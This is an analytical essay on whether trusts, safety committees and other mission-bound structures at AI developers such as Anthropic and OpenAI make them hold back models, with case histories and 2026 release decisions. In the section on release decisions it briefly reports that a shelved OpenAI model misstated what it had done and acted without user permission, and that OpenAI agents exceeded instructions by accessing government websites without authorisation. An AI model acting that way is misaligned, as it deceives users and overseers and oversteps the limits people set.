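The figure also leaves out the releases that executives change in advance. In the example, the overseers' objections succeed one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Suppose the executives know the overseers object, a block would delay the release by 20 weeks, and two more weeks of testing would satisfy everyone. Going ahead without the tests would delay the release by an average of 20 / 8 = 2.5 weeks, so the executives do better to run the tests. Overseers who would lose most disputes could then delay up to a fifth of all releases by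 two weeks without a dispute.

Even 2.5% could be valuable if the blocked releases were the most dangerous ones, but it would be worth little if the overseers tended to stop harmless models and miss the dangerous ones. The formula does not measure this difference because it counts blocks rather than the harm they prevent.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on 26 October, states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who make up a majority of the board. According to Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and shareholders elect another three. The exception to the trust's authority is the seventh director, whom it nominates but nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably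 control.

So the trust has its majority only if the founders' side accepts the seventh director. Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a release and replaced their three directors with people who agreed with them. They would have three of the seven votes. If the three shareholder-elected directors sided with the founders, the outcome would depend on the seventh director, whom the trustees could not remove on their own. Gadinis likewise warned that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

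Leaving the seventh board seat empty might be worse for the trust than filling it with an unsympathetic director. Under the charter in force in early October, loops found, the chief executive breaks ties on the board, and one of the trust's seats was vacant at the time. Anthropic may have changed the rule when it listed. If it did not, the founders' side could keep the seat empty by withholding consent from every nominee, then win a three-three split with the chief executive's tie-breaking vote.

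*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how their joint company casts its 50.1% of the general vote. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of his co-founders to agree with him, which makes Anthropic less dependent on one person than SpaceX is on Musk. However, four people who have worked together for years can still outvote all the other shareholders.

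The public documents are less clear about who can overrule the trust. Morley and colleagues described a shareholder supermajority's power to amend the trust as a safeguard for shareholders. They explained that the required supermajority would grow over time because the need for commitment would grow as the technology became more powerful.

Critics thought this safeguard might leave the trust with no power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. This only partly answers the objection, because any power to dismantle the trust must then be in the trust agreement,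 which Anthropic has not published.

The newsletter writer thezvi read the prospectus in detail and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters, and each employee's portion of those votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

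If this reading is right, the trust is better protected from outside investors than its critics feared, but less protected from the people who run the company. It is therefore much better suited to shielding the founders from investors than to binding the founders themselves. A founder who expected to be tempted later would want a trust that he and his staff could not override. This one can still embarrass the founders and slow them down, and to override it they would have to win over employees who have given away part of their wealth. That may be a real obstacle, but a power the founders could not take back would restrain them more.

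The trustees also need to know what the company is doing. According to Morley and colleagues, they have a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. But if executives launch a model without asking the board, there may be no board action to give notice of. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. This could bring the trustees into the discussion early, though how early depends largely on the leaders.

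It is harder to judge whether the trustees would ever disagree with Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, is another member, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. According to thezvi, the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke and Stubbs may be able to follow a technical argument about risk, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's researchers to make it. However, people with established careers elsewhere and no shares in the company have little to lose by objecting, so they may withstand the reaction better than specialists would.

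Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the Associated Press in a report carried by Boston 25 News that people in Silicon Valley live in "echo chambers" and sincerely think their work is good for humanity. Overseers from that world might not ask the right questions. This is a reason to choose some trustees from outside AI, though an outsider who relies on insiders for information may develop the same blind spots.

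The trust's position should become stronger as the founders leave. Their special share eventually expires, along with the employees' shares, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. So the trust may have little effect on release decisions now, when it has the least power, but a large effect in fifteen years. Judging it by what happens while the founders are in charge could therefore underestimate it.

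### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that oversees OpenAI's business, has a Safety and Security Committee that can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. The foundation can also appoint and remove the directors of the business. Delaware's attorney general described this arrangement in a statement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised.

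The statement also requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. An ordinary PBC board has to balance the two, so on paper OpenAI's directors have less freedom than Anthropic's to trade safety for money.

In the blocking formula, OpenAI's structure scores well on the power to stop a release. Anthropic's trustees would have to change the directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss the executives, and by that time the model might have been out for weeks. OpenAI's committee needs only to say no. (A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it later, so acting late is not always useless.)

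The Foundation is less likely to disagree with the business because they share many directors, so the same people may approve a launch plan in one meeting and supervise it in another. Two requirements in the statement are meant to limit this overlap. The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least one other director who was not. Two independent directors can raise concerns about a launch plan, but they can't outvote the rest of the board if the other directors support it.

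OpenAI's structure also has an outside enforcer that a normal PBC lacks. State attorneys general supervise charities, so officials in Delaware and California can go to court if the Foundation neglects its purpose, without owning shares. But they can also agree to relax the rules. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

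### Overseers who do too little

Critics of trusts, boards and charters usually argue that the overseers will give way. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) collects several versions of this argument. Nobody can write a bonus scheme that rewards an overseer for benefiting humanity, because that benefit can't be measured the way profit can. Overseers therefore have no financial reason to oppose a launch, while nearly everyone around them has a financial reason to want one.

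One of these versions comes from Gad Weiss's working paper *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2025), which concerns power that isn't written into any charter. As Fried and Reiter summarise it, venture capitalists pay in stages and can use the next payment to make a company give safety less priority. Large technology firms can do the same with whatever influence they have over a start-up. A founder the company can't do without can resist any focus on safety he dislikes.

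Investors' leverage, on this view, depends on the company needing their money. According to prospectus figures cited by thezvi, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. With reserves that large, no investor could put much pressure on the company by withholding a payment.

The leverage of business partners is harder to dismiss. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so the charter keeps them out of shareholder decisions, but they also supply its computing power. A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes puts Anthropic's cloud contracts at around $450 billion over seven to ten years. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and Anthropic can't cancel most of it, even if it has no new model to sell. These bills make delaying a release expensive even if the partners never threaten Anthropic.

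Weiss's point about founders also applies to those who want to wait. A founder whom nobody can replace could insist on delaying a launch, and the caution would then come from his informal power and his beliefs together, with little help from the trust. Where founders want to launch, the best defence is probably to have several of them. Anthropic's joint company gives each of its seven founders one vote, so one founder's threat to leave is less serious than it would be at a company with a single dominant founder.

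*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, looks at employees. In Fried and Reiter's summary, staff who are paid partly in shares become "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than about the mission. A company can't easily defy them, since its researchers could leave for a competitor within weeks. The note concludes that "amoral drift", the gradual move from a social purpose towards profit, may be inevitable.

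A structure that only slows the drift could still add restraint. Suppose a company would lose interest in its mission after four years without a trust and after nine years with one. If the most dangerous models arrive in years five to eight, the trust matters a great deal. Anthropic's voting rules may also slow the drift a little by giving more weight to employees who have pledged shares to charity. These employees have less to gain personally from a high share price, though they still have some reason to want one because it would make their gifts larger.

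### Overseers who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that overseers may do too little, but argue that overseers may also do too much. They study companies that raise money from investors and then let people the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. They call these people guardians and describe them as "agents without principals". Because nobody can hold the guardians to account, they may harm both investors and the mission they were protecting, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

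Fried and Reiter find only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In their view, the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and those who tried to dismiss Altman at OpenAI in 2023 ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. Investors at both companies had no way to remove the guardians. Anthropic has avoided such a crisis so far, perhaps because a supermajority of its shareholders can dismiss the trustees, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

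This is a serious argument about whether guardians are a good idea, but it does not support the selection explanation. Guardians can do too much only if they can change what a company does. If legal forms merely reflected founders' beliefs, the investors would have had nothing to fear. The argument does count against the structural explanation in a narrower way, because a failed attempt at restraint may leave a company less cautious than before.

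Three companies are also a small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. They note that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for about two decades before it broke down, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors can't remove. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes they discuss, but they don't specify for which side.

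Their account of the kill switch identifies a trade-off. If investors can dismiss the overseers, the overseers are less likely to wreck the company, but also less likely to win a justified fight with it. In the blocking formula, a kill switch lowers the chance that the overseers withstand the reaction. Overseers who know this may choose fights more carefully, or may avoid them altogether. No design removes both dangers, but a high threshold for dismissal and a narrow power to delay a release for a fixed period might together reduce both. A committee that could only impose a three-month delay would be much less able to ruin investors than one that could dismiss the chief executive.

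Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two developers would help society much, because competitors without guardians would rush to take the business those developers gave up. That may be true, but it concerns the effects of restraint, not whether the structure produces it. A company could hold back a model because of its trust, and a rival could release something similar a month later. The value of that month depends on how people use it. If the model is good at finding security flaws, for instance, software companies may have time to repair the worst of them.

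## Whether cautious founders choose mission-bound structures

The selection explanation assumes that founders who fear AI are more likely than other founders to choose a mission-bound structure. If they aren't, their fear can't explain why such structures and caution occur together. Only a few company histories bear on this assumption, and several fit it poorly.

### Measuring beliefs without circular reasoning

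Testing whether cautious founders choose mission-bound structures requires evidence of what founders said or did before they chose a structure, and preferably before they had a company to promote. If an observer infers that a founder fears AI because her company held back a model, and then explains the delay by her fear, the explanation can never fail, because every delay counts as proof of the fear. Inferring the fear from her company's legal form is also circular when the question is whether fear leads founders to choose that form.

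Interviews from later years are weak evidence by this standard. Dario Amodei told Time in 2024 that markets handle many things well but that AI also creates "externalities" (costs that fall on outsiders), such as risks to national security, and that he had wanted a company that could deal with them. He may have thought this in 2021, but by 2024 he had a trust to defend, and Anthropic's investors and clients had recently been asking whether a boardroom crisis like OpenAI's could happen there.

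Early statements are also imperfect evidence. Warning of catastrophe is easy and can attract donors, and a general fear of AI doesn't commit anyone to a particular legal form. Fried and Reiter argue that founders who let overseers override investors believe that the company should partly serve society at large, that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to run it that way, and that overseers who answer to nobody else can represent society instead. A founder could be terrified of AI and still reject the last of these beliefs, so a record of early warnings covers only some of what the selection explanation depends on.

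### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders chose

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk had been giving similar warnings since 2014. Later in 2015, they founded OpenAI with Greg Brockman and several others as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk had voiced their fears before OpenAI was founded, and the founders' stated reason for the nonprofit structure was to avoid pressure to make money, as the selection explanation predicts.

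But a charity with no investors is a much easier choice than a company whose overseers can overrule its investors. OpenAI arrived at the harder arrangement only in 2019, after its directors realised that donations would not pay for their plans. They moved the operating business into a for-profit subsidiary, which could take $1 billion from Microsoft, and kept control of it. Fried and Reiter think the charity's legal status probably required them to keep control. Fried was blunter in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, telling Gioino (2026) that OpenAI never chose its arrangement, apart from the original nonprofit.

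In 2019, OpenAI's leaders told investors in writing that the mission came before profit and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", which is some sign that the leaders still meant to put the mission first. But the words about financial return disappeared from the mission statement in the same reorganisation. OpenAI is good evidence that worried founders chose a nonprofit in 2015, but it does little to show that they wanted overseers with power over investors.

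Anthropic is a much clearer case. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, another future co-founder, helped write a widely read paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. Amodei later worked on OpenAI's charter and the GPT-2 announcement, also before Anthropic existed. No existing charity limited the founders' choice of structure, and Fried told Gioino that they "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted". They also ignored venture capitalists' usual advice, which according to Time is to innovate on the product and leave the structure of the business alone.

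Even so, experience as well as fear of AI set Anthropic's founders apart. They had spent years working under OpenAI's nonprofit board, and Time reports that this made them want to do things differently. They kept the idea of disinterested overseers but gave investors more protection through the kill switch. People with the same fears but no experience of OpenAI might have designed a different structure or none at all.

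### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, so at least one founder was worried well before Google bought the company in 2014. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's 1843 Magazine, DeepMind could have remained independent. But Google could supply computing power and cash, and the founders negotiated strict independence as part of the deal.

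DeepMind's leaders later sought more independence from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that they proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use. They reportedly argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Google reportedly objected that it had already put too much money into DeepMind for independence to make sense. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

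Managers of a subsidiary often want more freedom from its parent, and a spin-out might also have made DeepMind's founders richer. The nonprofit-style proposal is harder to explain that way, because it would probably have limited what they could earn. Their beliefs about AI therefore seem to have been part of the reason, though the account of their reasoning comes from unnamed people.

DeepMind's case may be evidence of a link between founders' beliefs and the structure they want, but not between their beliefs and the structure they get. DeepMind's founders had sold the company seven years before the talks about its structure ended, so they needed the owner's permission to change it. Anthropic's founders wrote their terms into the company's documents before most of their investors arrived. Two groups of founders with equal fears could therefore end up with very different legal forms because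 one group sold early.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

The selection explanation has a harder time with Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, because they started new companies and had no owner who could refuse them a mission-bound structure. Both had been senior figures at OpenAI, and Fried and Reiter describe them as reportedly among its most safety-oriented researchers. Gioino, crediting Fried and Reiter's paper, notes that neither adopted a structure with overseers who can override investors.

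Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), the company aims to safely develop superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans. It planned to use a small team and release no products before then. Having no launch deadlines could reduce commercial pressure without the need for trustees. But the plan lasts only as long as the founders and investors want it to, and the investors presumably expect a return eventually.

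Observers had doubts at the time. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #69*, believed Sutskever meant well but complained that his statements did not meaningfully explain how he would make the technology safe. In *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter saw "at best unclear" views on AI safety in another co-founder, Daniel Gross, who was best known as an investor. The commenter asked whether the founders objected only to short-term commercial pressure and intended to profit immensely later.

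These comments raise a measurement problem for any company with several founders. If one is frightened, one is mildly concerned and one mainly sees an opportunity, it isn't obvious what "the founders' beliefs" are. Anthropic's founders had at least worked together at OpenAI, and three of them had signed the GPT-2 announcement.

The evidence on Murati's beliefs is thinner. Fried and Reiter cite a press report that she had long tried to reform OpenAI or slow it down from within. The report concerns her conduct before she founded Thinking Machines Lab, so it meets the timing requirement, but it is second-hand and contains little about what she feared.

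Neither founder installed overseers, possibly because both had watched OpenAI's overseers fail. Sutskever was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and Murati briefly replaced him as chief executive before Altman returned within days. They may have stayed as worried about AI as before but become less convinced that a board can do much about it. Investors had watched the same events, so it had probably become harder for a new company to propose overseers. Both founders may also simply have wanted to run their own companies. The first two reasons would weaken the link between founders' fear of AI and their choice of structure only for companies founded after the crisis.

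### Musk and xAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. That same month he founded xAI in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company. A pause would have helped a new company that was well behind its competitors, so the letter is weaker evidence that he feared AI than his warnings in 2014, when he had no AI company to promote.

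According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI changed its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which doesn't mention AI, while Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. xAI had no trustees or charity to enforce its purpose, and it gave up its benefit corporation status after 13 months.

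In March 2024, while it was a benefit corporation, xAI published the weights, or learned parameters, of its model Grok-1. Once weights are public, the developer can't recall them or stop people from removing safeguards. In July 2025, after becoming an ordinary company again, xAI launched Grok 4 without the safety report that its main American rivals usually publish with a new model, though it published one the following month. As far as outsiders can tell, xAI neither delayed nor restricted either model for safety reasons. Grok-1 was well behind the best models of its day, so there may have been little reason to withhold it. Still, these two releases don't suggest that being a benefit corporation made xAI cautious or that giving up that status made it less so.

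Musk's record also casts doubt on how closely one person's choices of legal form follow his beliefs. Between 2015 and 2024 he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, then had a company that started as an ordinary corporation, became a benefit corporation and changed back. His public warnings about AI changed much less over that period. His private views may have changed, and he was only one of several founders at OpenAI, but something besides fear of AI must explain why his later company changed status twice within 14 months.

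### Stated concern against structure

The table sorts developers by whether at least one founder had expressed serious concern about AI before the company chose its structure, and by whether the company has overseers who can override investors. For DeepMind, Alphabet counts as the investor.

| | Overseers who can override investors | No such overseers |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious concern beforehand** | OpenAI, Anthropic | DeepMind (asked for independence, and Alphabet refused), Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab (concern reported second-hand), xAI (benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024) |
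| **No such concern on record** | None | Meta, Alibaba |

The bottom row is nearly useless as a test because Meta began as a social network and Alibaba as an online marketplace, and their founders chose legal forms long before anyone was building large AI models. A proper comparison needs founders who set out to build advanced AI without fearing it. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute lists as for-profit companies, might supply such cases, but their founders' early views are harder to establish.

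Four of the six developers in the top row are in the column that the selection explanation doesn't predict, for different reasons. DeepMind's leaders wanted something closer to a mission-bound structure but couldn't get it. xAI's position depends on what counts as a structure. If PBC status alone were enough, xAI would have belonged in the left column with Anthropic for 13 months, even though nobody independent of Musk could enforce its purpose. This is a good reason to classify developers by who oversees them rather than by company type.

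DeepMind may also help show what structures do. The founders of both DeepMind and Anthropic wanted protection from ordinary corporate control, but only Anthropic's founders got it. Alphabet reportedly refused because of the money it had invested, a reason unrelated to how cautious DeepMind's founders were. If DeepMind held back models as readily as Anthropic, that would suggest that Anthropic's trust adds little. The comparison is rough, because Google's executives have a say in what DeepMind releases and Google's advertising business can pay for any delay. But it removes some of the difference in founders' beliefs that spoils most other comparisons.

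### Other reasons to choose a structure

Tax and fundraising may explain part of OpenAI's choice to form as a nonprofit in 2015. Donations funded it at first, and American donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income. A nonprofit made sense for a research laboratory with rich backers and no product, whatever the founders thought about catastrophe. These reasons can't explain Anthropic's trust, which isn't a charity.

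Needing investors mostly gives a company reason to avoid overseers. The owners of the clothing company Patagonia transferred it to a purpose trust and a nonprofit in 2022, but they had no outside investors to persuade. Of the three companies with guardians that Fried and Reiter found, only Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's chose the arrangement deliberately. Training large models costs so much that few AI founders can do without investors, so even very worried founders may decide that they can't raise enough money with the structure they would like.

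Founders might also want a trust because it keeps investors from taking over the board. Anthropic offers some evidence for this. Fried and Reiter report that the co-founder Daniela Amodei was one of the four directors its trust had appointed as of April 2026. A trust that appoints a founder to the board is clearly not much of a threat to the founders. But founders who want only control can get it more simply with supervoting shares, as Musk and Zuckerberg have done. A trust brings extra people into decisions, which Fried told Gioino "can throw sand in the gears". Anthropic's founders accepted that drawback, so wanting control probably doesn't fully explain their choice.

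Recruiting is a more plausible rival explanation. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety work at OpenAI, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic shortly afterwards. A founder with no fear of AI would still want to hire people like Leike, and a trust might help. But Leike was leaving a company that a nonprofit controlled, and he said it needed a change of culture. Researchers who know a company from the inside may not care much about its charter, so a trust is probably better for attracting people who have only read about the company.

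xAI is the best evidence that reputation matters. It dropped its benefit-corporation status quietly in May 2024, but according to the Future of Life Institute it went on describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, until at least May 2025. Its lawyers may have made a mistake. Whatever the cause, xAI was able to claim the good name of the status for months after giving up the duties that went with it. A status this easy to claim is a poor signal of what founders believe. Anthropic's trust is harder to discard quietly, so reputation alone is a less convincing explanation of it.

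### How strong the link is

Both AI developers with overseers who can override investors had founders who already feared AI, which probably explains why the link seems so obvious. But testing the selection explanation also requires the share of worried founders who chose such overseers. That share is two out of six (33%), or three out of six (50%) if DeepMind's request counts as a choice. With only six companies, reclassifying one changes the result considerably. The companies also aren't independent of each other, since people from OpenAI started four of the other five.

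A rate of 33% could still produce a lot of selection, depending on how common cautious founders are. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that cautious founders wait 10 weeks and others wait 2, and that a third of cautious founders adopt a structure and no others do. Those who adopt one would have waited 10 weeks anyway. If half of all founders are cautious, those without a structure wait an average of 5.2 weeks, so selection alone creates a gap of 4.8 weeks. If 90% are cautious, most founders without a structure are cautious too, so their average wait rises to about 8.9 weeks and the gap shrinks to about 1.1 weeks.

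The leading developers founded to build advanced AI look more like the 90% case, at least if we measure caution by public warnings. Nearly all had a founder who had warned about the technology, including Musk, whose company shows little sign of release caution. Stated fear therefore looks close to a precondition for installing overseers at an AI developer, but it is a poor predictor of which worried founders will install them. The selection explanation could still be right if Anthropic's founders feared AI more deeply than Musk did, or trusted overseers more than Sutskever did, but the founders' public statements are not precise enough to establish either.

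## Whether mission-bound developers held back more in 2026

Founders' fear of AI doesn't reliably lead to a mission-bound structure, but developers with one might still be more careful with their models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose overseers can override investors, held models back. Google and Meta, which have no such overseers, also restricted or delayed a model. For most of these decisions, it is unclear whether a trustee or committee member was involved.

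### The release decisions

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April was part of a longer delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the general public. If the February date is right, Anthropic had the model for about two months before announcing it, which is hard to explain as a publicity stunt. But Anthropic probably spent some of those weeks on ordinary testing, and the dates come from Amodei himself.

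OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI therefore held back some of the model's abilities for longer than the model itself.

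OpenAI was stricter with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

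Beaumont called this a delay and Zeff called it a cancellation. Either way, customers soon had a replacement. According to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, at most seven weeks after the earliest date in October that GPT-6.1 could have come out. It is unconfirmed whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired GPT-6.1 or a separate model that would have come out in November anyway.

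Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google's reason is unconfirmed, so the restriction may have been due to a chip shortage rather than caution. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and a weak source, reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, the restriction didn't slow Google down much.

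In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he also implied the industry did not need to slow down. He therefore had a reason to present Meta as already careful enough.

Anthropic disclosed another restriction on 30 November. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a broader pause on new advanced models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public three weeks earlier, so either the pause began after that release or it covers only some models.

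| Decision | Date in 2026 | Stated reason | Likely cost | On record as deciding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations | April, within a delay from February to June | Ability to find and exploit security flaws | Part of a lead of several months | Amodei defended it; the trust's part is unconfirmed | Fortune; Tech Trenches |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | "Critical" cyber ability | Sales of the blocked abilities | The company; individuals unconfirmed | OpenAI; Axios |
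| Meta delays Muse | Disclosed in mid-September | Safety and security | Unconfirmed | Zuckerberg disclosed it | ETV Bharat |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Deception; acting without permission | Up to seven weeks of sales | Jain explained it; the final decision-maker is unconfirmed | Zeff; Beaumont |
| Google restricts first access to Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Unconfirmed | Probably small | Unconfirmed | 9to5Google |
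| Anthropic postpones general release of some models | Disclosed on 30 November | Weak detection of misuse | "Costly delays", with no figure | Amodei announced it | Business Today; Scripps News |

The mission-bound developers' decisions look stricter. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and OpenAI dropped a planned launch, while Google's restriction was probably short and the length of Meta's delay is unconfirmed. But no conventional developer was in Anthropic's position, with an unusually dangerous model and, by Amodei's account, a lead of several months.

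The table has no row for xAI, whose earlier releases showed little sign of caution, because no comparable decision there has come to light.

### Pauses in training

Some reports confused a delay in Anthropic's training with a decision about release. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The summary attached to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a six-week delay of the model's release. But Anthropic hadn't begun pretraining, so it had no finished model to release. The launch may come six weeks late, or Anthropic may make up the time.

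Amodei presented the training delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. Business Today reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and monitoring. The company is also making its model weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects will continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

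OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions. According to Beaumont, some had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 within two months.

A developer can postpone training and launch a model in the same few weeks. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two weeks later. Including the training pauses in the table would credit the two mission-bound developers with holding back models that did not yet exist.

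Training pauses are also harder for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

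### What part the overseers played

Beaumont attributes the GPT-6.1 decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, but does not mention the Foundation's safety committee. Scripps News credits Amodei with Anthropic's November decision, but does not mention the trust. It is unconfirmed whether overseers started, approved or changed any of the four decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they have to publish so little.

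A delayed release is unlikely to show any influence from the trust because of Anthropic's own rules. Under its safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The board and the trust must both approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to risks that other developers create anyway, so the trustees have nothing to approve if Amodei decides to hold a model back.

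So Anthropic's launches may reveal more about the trust than its delays do. If the trustees had refused to approve Fable 5 in June, or had approved it only with extra safeguards, that would be good evidence of added restraint. Whether Fable 5 or Fable 5.2 needed their approval is unconfirmed.

Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, the same month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. He also attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano may have pressed OpenAI to shelve the model, or OpenAI may have chosen him because its leaders were already becoming more cautious. The timing could equally be a coincidence, since the researchers' test results would explain the decision without him.

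The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of executives.

The lack of visible intervention by the trustees fits both explanations. They may have had no reason to object to Amodei's plans for Mythos, or they may have objected to an earlier plan in private, and he may then have announced the new one as his own. Executives have little reason to disclose that they were overruled, as do overseers who want to keep the executives' trust.

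The silence is only weak evidence that overseers changed nothing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose overseers changed three in ten such decisions, but only one change in ten became public. The chance of hearing nothing about four separate decisions would be 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If overseers never changed anything, it would be 100%, which is only about 1.13 times as high.

Better records would help. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that developers name the person responsible for each important decision and record who challenged it beforehand. They call an unused, untested power to stop a model "a claim, not a fact". But they think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of stops. Such a count would include launch plans that executives revised before anyone had to block them. A developer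 could inflate the count by recording trivial changes, which is one reason to follow their suggestion and let an independent supervisor read the full record.

### Causes that affect every developer

Developers with different structures may have acted alike in 2026 because they faced the same dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. In some cases, it could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. A company that makes such a model can expect blame if criminals use it, no matter who elects its directors.

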